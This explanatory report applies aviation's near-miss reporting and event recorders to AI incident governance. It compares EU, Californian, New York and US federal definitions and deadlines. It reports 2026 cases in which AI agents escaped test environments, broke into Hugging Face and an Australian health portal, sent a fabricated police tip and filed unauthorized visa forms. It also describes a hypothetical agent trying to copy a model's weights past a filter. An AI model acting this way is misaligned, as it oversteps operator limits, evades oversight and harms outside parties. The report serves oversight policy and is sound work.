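# Near-miss reporting, event recorders and continuous safety monitoring for AI systems

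## How aviation learns from failures, and what AI would need to copy

Near-miss reporting, event recorders and continuous safety monitoring help an industry learn from its failures, including minor ones. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event recorder preserves what a system did before and during a failure. Continuous monitoring checks routine operation against safety limits, whether or not anyone has complained. Commercial aviation built all three over several decades and connected them, so that one airline's findings can change how the others fly. Developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) have so far built only parts of such a system.

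### The close call before TWA 514

In October 1974, an air traffic controller cleared a US airliner descending towards Dulles International Airport, outside Washington, for an approach to runway 12. The captain took the clearance as permission to go straight down to 1,800 feet. That altitude was right for about six nautical miles out, but much too low for the hills the aircraft still had to cross. After an uneventful landing, the crew went back over the chart and realized that they had been at 1,800 feet some 25 nautical miles out.

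That January the airline had started a program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, and the crew used it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, later described the airline's response in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). A company representative spoke to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would now withhold this clearance until a flight was about 30 nautical miles out, and would watch such flights on radar when they had time. Several company pilots looked at the chart, and each read it correctly. The airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent a cautionary notice to its own crews.

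The NTSB did not name the airline. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* identified it as United and noted that there was then no way to pass the warning to other operators.

About six weeks later, on December 1, the captain of TWA Flight 514 received the same kind of clearance 44 nautical miles from Dulles, with no altitude restriction. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, discussed it with his crew and concluded that it did not apply. The Boeing 727 flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

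The October near miss never reached pilots at other airlines. The FAA did hear about it, according to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) in NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK. The NTSB's fuller account adds that the FAA heard through a contact at one airport tower. Better sharing might not have been enough, because the US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act on this problem, which it had known about for several years, among the contributing factors.

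Witnesses also told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and urged the FAA to offer immunity to those who reported. In May 1975 the FAA announced a reporting program. It soon recognized that pilots would not trust a program run by the agency that enforced the rules, so it asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, as a voluntary program that keeps reporters' names confidential and shields them from some penalties. A summary of its first quarter, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports and 130 bulletins alerting the FAA and others to possible hazards; 108 of the bulletins drew a response. About 26 years after the launch, NASA put the total at more than 558,000 reports.

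### Six steps, several institutions

Reporting is one step in a longer cycle, and aviation divides the work among several bodies.

1. Define: the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets out what counts as an accident in an annex to its founding convention, and states build their own rules on it.
2. Record: airlines carry the flight recorders that regulators such as the FAA require.
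3. Monitor: airlines analyze data from ordinary flights to find departures from safety limits before an accident, a practice known in the US as Flight Operational Quality Assurance.
4. Report: NASA collects confidential reports through ASRS, and many airlines run their own schemes alongside it.
5. Investigate: the NTSB, which neither operates airlines nor regulates them, establishes the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes.
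6. Fix and verify: the FAA changes rules and equipment requirements, and the NTSB tracks whether the FAA has acted on its recommendations.

The response to Flight 514 led to changes that made flying safer even for pilots who had never heard of the United crew or of ASRS. The NTSB sent the FAA 14 recommendations. AeroSafety World's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* recounts that, even before the final report came out, the FAA had ordered all air carriers to install equipment that warns a crew when the ground is close. The FAA also revised its procedures so that controllers would issue altitude restrictions on approaches of this kind.

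A cycle can fail at any of these points. United's program was good at collecting a report and reasonably good at investigating it, but the lesson did not reach anyone outside the company. NASA's account of ASRS accordingly emphasizes feedback to pilots, controllers and the industry more than efficient collection and storage of reports.

### Why accidents alone teach too slowly

An industry that waits for accidents gets very little information once accidents become rare. Take a kind of crash that happens once a year on average, and suppose that a new procedure halves the risk. If crashes occur independently of one another, a year without one has a probability of about 37 percent under the old procedure and 61 percent under the new. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the procedure works, and it could take a decade or more to be confident. Now suppose that the same mistake also produces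 200 premature descents a year, which the airlines' monitoring picks up. A fall from 200 to 100 would be obvious within months. (Whether fewer premature descents also means fewer crashes needs evidence of its own.)

Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, described the US accident rate as one of the lowest in the world and argued that further improvement depended on timely safety information. Reynard, who directed ASRS at the time, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that human error stood out more clearly as a cause of accidents as aircraft and ground equipment improved.

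Human error is hard to reconstruct from wreckage. The NTSB had to infer what the captain of Flight 514 was thinking from a cockpit voice recording, but the United captain could explain his own mistake. He believed that the clearance allowed an immediate descent, looked at the side view of the approach, and missed the minimum altitude for the earlier segment. This kind of explanation is the main thing a voluntary report adds to recorded data. Voluntary reports are less useful for counting incidents since, as NASA itself warns, they are not a representative sample of what happens in the air.

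### The same terms applied to AI

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or another program. Its trajectory is the full sequence of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results during one task, and is AI's closest equivalent to the contents of a flight recorder. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text produced before an answer or an action. The trace can help explain why an agent did something, but it may not accurately describe what caused the behavior.

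To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a company assigns an agent to repair software inside a sealed test environment and forbids it to contact outside computers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to an incident | An engineer misconfigures the network filter and leaves a route open to the internet. |
| Deviation | A measured departure from a stated safety limit in routine operation, whether or not anything went wrong | The company allows 50 tool calls between safety checks; the logs show runs of 80. |
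| Near miss | An event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, through luck or because a safeguard held | The agent finds the open route and writes a command to log in to another firm's server, but the task times out before the command runs. |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a limit set for it | The command runs, and the agent gets into the server. |

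In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or major damage, while an incident is a less severe event that compromises safety. Many of the "incident reports" in ASRS therefore describe what the table calls near misses. AI laws and databases also define these terms differently from one another, which matters a lot when a legal duty depends on the definition.

### Where AI stands

Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors news media for AI incidents. Two independent collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, also take submissions from the public. Journalists mostly hear about events after someone has been harmed, and seldom about those that a safeguard stopped. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that other high-risk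 fields detect near misses as part of routine surveillance and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Companies know more than outsiders do, and they largely choose what to disclose. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) counted about 30 accounts of agents going astray that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the agents reached outside parties. He also listed delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before someone detected an event, notified those affected or confirmed what had happened. The article is an opinion piece, and Parnes has an interest in the matter as an executive at a security vendor. Nobody outside the companies can say how many events they left undisclosed.

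The US government has begun to ask for more. In October, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure from cyberattack, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is their term for highly capable AI. They define a control incident, roughly, as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise limits or oversight set by its operator. They also cover near misses, which they define, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, as events that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The ten practices, all voluntary, run from preparation to notifying the government and informing the public.

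Binding duties exist, but they are narrower. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, and recommended a system for reporting adverse events after release. California's SB 53, passed later that year, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth covers certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer (text quoted by Sidhu and colleagues). New York adopted the same definition. The reporting duty in the European Union's AI Act covers serious harm, disruption or breaches of fundamental rights that have already occurred. An AI developer whose agent had a near miss like the United crew's at Dulles would in most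 cases have no legal duty to report it.

The idea of closing that gap with aviation's methods predates the agent incidents of 2026. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (May 2023) that cataloging AI harms, such as discrimination and manipulation, from media reports does nothing to prevent them. He proposed giving developers, designers and deployers of AI incentives to report near misses and to share how they prevented a serious incident. He wrote that aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach could serve as a guide, so they would not need to invent the system.

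The proposal fits today's AI companies rather well. Much like United in 1974, a developer can find a problem in its own records and warn its own staff, and its competitors may learn nothing. Nor can companies rely on automated monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, and not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. But an AI system differs from an aircraft in ways that affect every step of the cycle:

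- One model runs as many copies. When several United pilots read the chart correctly, the airline could reasonably treat the captain's misreading as one man's error. Copies of a model share the same learned parameters, so a failure that appears once may be latent in every deployment. Researchers have not settled whether to count such a failure once or once per deployment.
- Failures unfold at machine speed. Some five minutes passed between Flight 514's clearance and its crash, and even so the controller who saw its altitude on his screen called too late. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in that time, which leaves little room for a person to notice and step in.
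- Outsiders often cannot see what happened. Anyone could find the wreckage on Mount Weather. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers its trajectory stays with the vendor, as Parnes points out, and a firm whose systems the agent entered has only its own logs. Other evidence may sit with cloud providers or with companies that built products on the model, so no single party has the whole picture.

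## Deciding which events count and which must be reported

The first step in building a reporting system is to choose its trigger, the rule that determines which events people must report. This choice can determine whether a regulator hears of a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the nonprofit research organization GovAI. California also has a reporting law, but state officials said the breach did not meet its threshold.

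Definitions of a reportable event differ mainly on whether harm must already have happened. They also differ on whether to include failures during model training or testing, and events started by an outside attacker.

### What the public databases count

A public database can use a broad definition because its entries don't lead to fines. The OECD defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. This category includes near misses and dangerous conditions that have not yet caused harm.

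The AI Incident Database uses a single category for harm and near harm. An event qualifies if someone alleges that it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment and that an AI system played a part. Editors can therefore open an entry based on a news story. The database doesn't exclude failures during training or internal testing, though few of those become public.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

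The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify. Two separate duties use this definition.

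Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states).

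Few companies will have to meet these deadlines soon, because hardly any system will have the legal status that Article 73 requires until the main high-risk duties take effect. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have had to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits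 the five-day category best, because that category doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without authorization, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
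- Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face breach fits that description of a cyberattack, but the law also requires harm on the same scale.

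Only the clause on deception can cover an event that caused no harm, and it is narrow. If an agent openly tries to get past a network filter and fails, it has not deceived anyone, so its developer need not report the attempt. The law also defines the term in two different ways. Under the whistleblower protections, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts if it damages property, even if no one is injured. An engineer and her employer can therefore be working from different definitions.

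New York began with a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened either to replace its entire text with California's or to veto it, then reached a compromise with the bill's sponsor. The amended act shares California's list of incidents but keeps a shorter reporting deadline. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives that deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

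### Control incidents in the federal practices

The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026, in their *Key Practices*, starts from what the agent did: significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Such actions count during development, evaluation or use, even if they affect nobody outside the company. Near misses form a separate category. (A recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

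The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent hacks into another company. An agent may also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorization.

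Two words in the definition, "implicit" and "significant", leave a lot to judgment. The policy that an agent compromises may be implicit, which is sensible because no operator can write down everything an agent should not do. But two companies may therefore classify the same action differently. The agencies also do not state how large an action must be to count as significant.

"Uninstructed" is the most contested part of the definition. It means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a web page (a prompt injection), and a company's purchasing agent reads the page and sends the attacker a confidential price list. Under a footnote to the definition, the attacker's command counts as an instruction, so the company has had a security breach but not a control incident.

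Parnes calls this a blind spot. He also objects that the agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, although none of the outside parties hit in the incidents he lists was doing either at the time. The agencies have a reason for drawing the line there. The question, as the National Law Review puts it, is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and engineers learn less about that when an outsider supplied the command. Existing cybersecurity rules may also cover the attack.

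Whoever has to file the report may see only the result. If an agent has emailed a price list to a stranger, it could take weeks to find out whether a hidden command was responsible. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece that supports the distinction, argues that different causes may require different investigations. That justifies recording the cause, but it doesn't justify making the duty to report depend on it. A better form would require the filer to describe the unauthorized action at once and let them add the cause later.

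The test can also be hard to apply when there is no attacker. Parnes writes that in Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent that attacks a real company under those conditions might be following the instructions it received. The agencies would probably count such a case, since their examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error, but the definition itself leaves this unclear.

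MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its updated incident-response guidance, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Definition | Does it require actual harm? | Does it include near misses? | Does it cover training, testing and internal use? |
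|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, for an incident | Separately, as hazards | Yes, as part of development and use |
| AI Incident Database | No | Yes | Yes, if the event becomes known |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes | No | Largely not before release, except for tests in real-world conditions |
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | No | Unclear: the Act's preamble mentions development, but its scope excludes testing before release |
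| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | Only some cases of deception | Internal use, yes; a model partway through its first training run, unclear |
| New York, RAISE | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| *Key Practices* | No | Yes, as a separate category | Yes |

### Recipients, deadlines and penalties

| Regime | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Confidentiality | In force |
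|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Set by member states | Authorities must protect confidential information | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Authorities must protect confidential information | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
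| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Exempt from public-records requests | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination; 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The department may pass reports to other government bodies | January 2027 |
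| *Key Practices* | NIST and NSA centers for super intelligence | No binding deadline | None | No provision on legal privilege | October 2026, voluntary |

Reports under California's 24-hour rule go to a different recipient from those under its 15-day rule. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Sending a form to the Office of Emergency Services may not be enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same arrangement in New York.

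Some companies that must report cannot be fined for failing to. In California, any developer of a frontier model must report, but only a "large" one, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, can be fined for not doing so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's amendment adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. For a company of that size, $1 million is not much of a deterrent on its own. New York's law also gives individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

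Members of the public can file reports in both states but will get limited information back. California's emergency office must publish anonymized, aggregated information once a year from January 2027, and New York's department begins its annual reports a year later. California officials may also send individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

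There is no general federal duty to report control incidents. The agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal obligations, such as reporting cyberattacks to CISA, and then to share details of control incidents and near misses voluntarily. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

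Federal guidance can also become binding through state law. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and any breach of that standard then also violates state law. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. The *Key Practices* would need proper reporting standards to qualify, but being voluntary would not disqualify them, because California's provision expressly includes guidance.

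### Three events under seven definitions

The entries below apply each definition to the Hugging Face breach and two less dramatic events. In the first, which Parnes lists among incidents that reached outside parties, AI agents submitted visa forms to the US State Department without authorization. In the second, which is hypothetical, an agent tries to copy a model's weights to an outside server during an internal test, and a network filter blocks the connection. Apart from the California officials' view of the Hugging Face breach, the entries are interpretations of each definition's wording, not rulings.

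| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa forms | Blocked copying attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident, if the break-in counts as harm to property or a violation of protected rights | Probably a hazard, unless the forms caused harm | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident, if someone alleges harm or near harm | Incident, as near harm, if it becomes known |
| EU, high-risk systems | Not reportable: the agents were not a high-risk system | Not reportable, for the same reason | Not reportable |
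| EU, general-purpose models | Arguably reportable; OpenAI notified the authorities | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| California, SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to officials | Not reportable without injury, catastrophic harm or qualifying deception | Not reportable, unless the agent used deception that meets the law's conditions |
| New York, RAISE | Probably the same as in California, had the law been in force | As in California | As in California |
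| *Key Practices* | Control incident | Control incident, if the action was "significant" | Near miss |

The visa forms are a borderline case under the federal agencies' definition. The agencies give unauthorized communication with outside parties as an example, but a single harmless form might not be significant. A company could log a few forms as a minor deviation and still be following the definition.

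Even the blocked attempt could be classified either way. Most people would call it a near miss because the filter stopped it. But the agent tried to do something that its operator had at least implicitly forbidden, so one could say that the attempt itself compromised the policy. Companies should settle this in advance, because otherwise their counts of incidents and near misses will not be comparable. The simplest convention is to call an event a near miss if the limit that mattered most stopped the action.

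### Three clocks

A reporting deadline is of little use unless it is clear which event starts the reporting period. On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI detected the breach in August and notified Australia on September 10, which Parnes notes was 84 days after the breach.

That figure combines two intervals with different causes. Detection took 44 to 74 days, depending on the day in August when it happened, and notification took another 10 to 40 days. Better monitoring could have led to earlier detection, but a legal deadline that starts at discovery could only have sped up notification.

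If the breach had been reportable, a 15-day limit from discovery would have expired between August 16 and September 15, so the notice could have been on time or more than three weeks late. A 72-hour limit from discovery would have expired by September 3 at the latest. But New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could spend a month examining a suspicious log before reaching that conclusion, and then report within three days. California's 15 days from discovery could then require an earlier report than New York's 72 hours, depending on how regulators interpret "discovering".

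The same distinction helps with the other delays on Parnes's list. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and by Anthropic's account 72 days passed before someone detected it. About four months passed before Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. These delays and the Australian one are measured to different endpoints, so comparing them cannot show which company was slowest. A useful record would give the time of the event, the first automatic alert, the first time a person recognized the problem, the decision to classify it, and each notice sent.

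Reporting to a regulator is also separate from notifying the victim. The reporting duties in California and New York are owed to state officials, who could have done little to help Services Australia. The *Key Practices* call for developers to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target. A company writing its own procedure would benefit from separate deadlines for notifying the authorities and the affected parties.

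### How broad the trigger should be

GovAI's brief notes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. The brief concludes that current regimes leave important gaps both in discovering incidents and in learning from them. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

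The Hugging Face case strongly supports this because officials explicitly said that the event was below the threshold. The broader claim about how the public found out is weaker evidence. California exempts reports from disclosure under its public-records law and has yet to publish its first annual summary, so a regulator could have received reports that the public doesn't know about. A developer with a duty to report near misses could also fail to notice them. A broader reporting trigger would not have shortened the months that passed before OpenAI detected the Medicare breach.

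GovAI proposes several other changes alongside the broader trigger. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its source. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, a step EU rules do not currently require. Developers would then have to plan fixes, and follow-up would ensure that they made those fixes and that the lessons reached others in the industry. The brief also proposes a trial of safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

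On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told other leaders that AI users encounter serious failures and near misses that may not trigger existing requirements but that everyone could still learn from. He proposed a small international pilot, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, and consider a wider framework later.

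Volume is the most obvious objection. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 meets the definition of a near miss, that company alone would file 100 reports a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. That is roughly six times as many as ASRS received from the whole of US aviation in its first quarter. The real rate is unknown and could be much lower, but agents operate at a much larger scale than pilots, and a small government office could easily end up with reports that nobody reads.

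The work each report takes depends on what it has to contain. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, so it takes little time to fill in. Finding out what happened takes more work, especially if a regulator expects an investigation after every report.

Legal exposure is harder to dismiss. The National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that parties demand in lawsuits, and the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A company that carefully records 500 near misses could give an opponent in a future lawsuit 500 pieces of evidence that it knew about a problem. California exempts reports from public-records requests, but its law does not bar officials from using a report against the company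 that filed it. Under those conditions, lawyers will tend to advise a narrow reading of the definition, even if engineers disagree.

These objections are much stronger against requiring a full, individual report on every close call than against recording every one. A developer could log all near misses internally, report the serious ones within days and send the regulator periodic totals for the rest, with a sample of cases. Investigators would examine an even smaller number. This seems the best available design, though nobody has tried it on AI agents at scale. Aviation similarly requires operators to report accidents, while ASRS collects voluntary reports of close calls.

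A reporting system that accepts many kinds of events also needs reports that people can compare quickly. The Eurasia Review piece suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained the event, and its effects. Near-miss reports could usefully include which safeguard stopped the event, or whether it was luck.

### Scoring severity

Tiers of this kind require a way to rank events. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organizations to set up severity scoring for both control incidents and near misses, based on the agent's actions and their impact on internal or external systems. They leave a scoring scheme to future work, but say some of their practices may apply only above a certain severity. Until a common scale exists, each company can influence how much of the guidance it has to follow through how it scores its own incidents.

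Scoring events by actual impact alone does not work for near misses, because nearly all of them would receive a zero. Airline safety specialists faced the same problem, and in 2010 the ARMS working group published a method called Event Risk Classification that relies on two questions. If the event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

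The invented copying attempt shows how this would apply to AI. The most credible bad outcome is that a model's weights end up on a server the developer does not control, which is very serious. The event ranks near the top of the scale if the filter was the last barrier, and lower if the server would also have rejected the upload and the weights were encrypted. An agent's rude email to a real customer does more actual harm than the failed copying attempt, but should rank below it.

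The word "credible" is the weak point, because an engineer under pressure can always find a reason that the worst outcome would not have happened. It helps if someone outside the team scores the event, and if the record keeps actual and potential harm as separate numbers so that others can check them.

### One fault, many copies

Even with an agreed definition, people can count the same failures in different ways. According to the Eurasia Review piece, the UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorized real-world actions across 10 of the 122 runs in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation. Someone compiling statistics could record this as one incident, 10 or 19. None of these counts would show how often ordinary products fail, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

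Developers disclosed about 30 accounts, but Parnes estimates from his own tally of lab reports and documented instances that the number is most likely over 80.

Counting incidents becomes harder after release, when one model runs as thousands of copies. Suppose a fault makes an agent ignore a spending limit under certain conditions, and it appears in 40 of the two million times customers run the agent in a month. It is best to record one fault, 40 events and two million runs, which gives a rate of one event per 50,000 runs. Listing a single fault makes clear that one repair could prevent all 40 events. The event count is still needed to show that the fault keeps recurring and to check whether a partial fix has reduced the number, say from 40 to 10.

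Existing definitions give some guidance on when to group events together. The federal definition covers "one or more" agents, so a group of agents acting together can count as a single control incident. The AI Incident Database lets editors attach "variants" to an existing entry when the same system causes similar harm for the same reasons.

In California, how incidents are counted could decide whether the law applies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from "a single incident". If a faulty model caused $20 million of damage at each of 60 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion. The developer could count that as one incident above the threshold or as 60 incidents far below it, and the statute does not specify which is correct.

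## What recorders in aircraft, cars and robots capture

Nobody can classify or count an event properly without a record of what happened. Airliners have carried recorders for more than half a century, and many cars have had them since the 1990s. Engineers designed most of them to explain crashes, and some of the biggest gaps in their data appeared when investigators tried to use them to study near misses or automated driving.

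### Flight data recorders

An airliner carries two "black boxes". The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, while the cockpit voice recorder stores radio traffic and cockpit sounds. Both usually sit in the tail, the part most likely to survive a crash, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*.

*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), lists about 90 measurements that the recorder must capture. The sampling rate depends on how quickly a measurement can change. It is once a second for altitude and airspeed, and eight times a second for vertical acceleration. An older FAA rule requires the recorder to run continuously from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and requires the airline to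 keep the last 25 hours of data.

The memory is the most heavily protected part of a flight recorder. Curtiss-Wright's *Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023), a manufacturer's guide, lists the tests the memory module must survive, including an impact of 3,400 g, a 500-pound weight dropped 10 feet onto a quarter-inch spike, an hour at 1,100°C, and the pressure under 20,000 feet of water. A beacon transmits for 90 days so that searchers can find the recorder on the seabed.

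A recorder that survives a crash is useful only if it captured the right measurements. In 1991 and 1994, two Boeing 737s rolled over and dived into the ground, one near Colorado Springs and the other near Pittsburgh, killing 157 people. Both had flight data recorders, but neither recorded the rudder's position or how the pilots used the pedals. The NTSB needed more than four years to finish the Pittsburgh investigation. It concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

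A recorder can reveal that kind of fault only if it stores the command and the resulting movement separately, and this is true of any machine that carries out instructions. The NTSB asked for both to be recorded, and the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) expanded the list of required measurements.

### The two-hour loop

The cockpit voice recorder has a microphone near the pilots' heads. It picks up conversation, engine noise, warnings and the click of a switch. Investigators can use these sounds to work out details such as engine speed. The first models, in 1966, held 30 minutes of sound, and US rules later required two hours. Once the memory is full, the recorder keeps writing over the oldest sound for as long as it has power.

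A cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours works well for crashes. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that a catastrophic event cuts the electrical power, which stops the recorder and preserves the preceding two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft still has power and the recorder keeps running. The crew may taxi to the gate or fly on to another airport while it overwrites the evidence.

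In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco. It came down to about 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before it climbed away. A speaker quoted by FlightGlobal (2024) said about 1,000 people were on the four aircraft on the taxiway. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB found 33 other events with overwritten audio and in 2018 recommended recorders that hold 25 hours.

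The FAA had not adopted the recommendation when a series of near-collisions began on US runways in early 2023. On January 13, an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport without clearance while a Delta 737 was accelerating along it. An alarm sounded in the tower, the controller cancelled the takeoff, and the Delta crew braked in time.

After a near-collision at JFK, the recorders on both aircraft overwrote the audio. American's pilots then refused to give recorded interviews. Their union backed them, arguing that recording would make witnesses less candid, and the NTSB issued subpoenas, according to Flying's *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*. The NTSB (2024) had to rely on the crew's recollections, first documented a month after the event. It still concluded that interruptions and multitasking had distracted the captain, but the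 audio would probably have shown what he was paying attention to from minute to minute.

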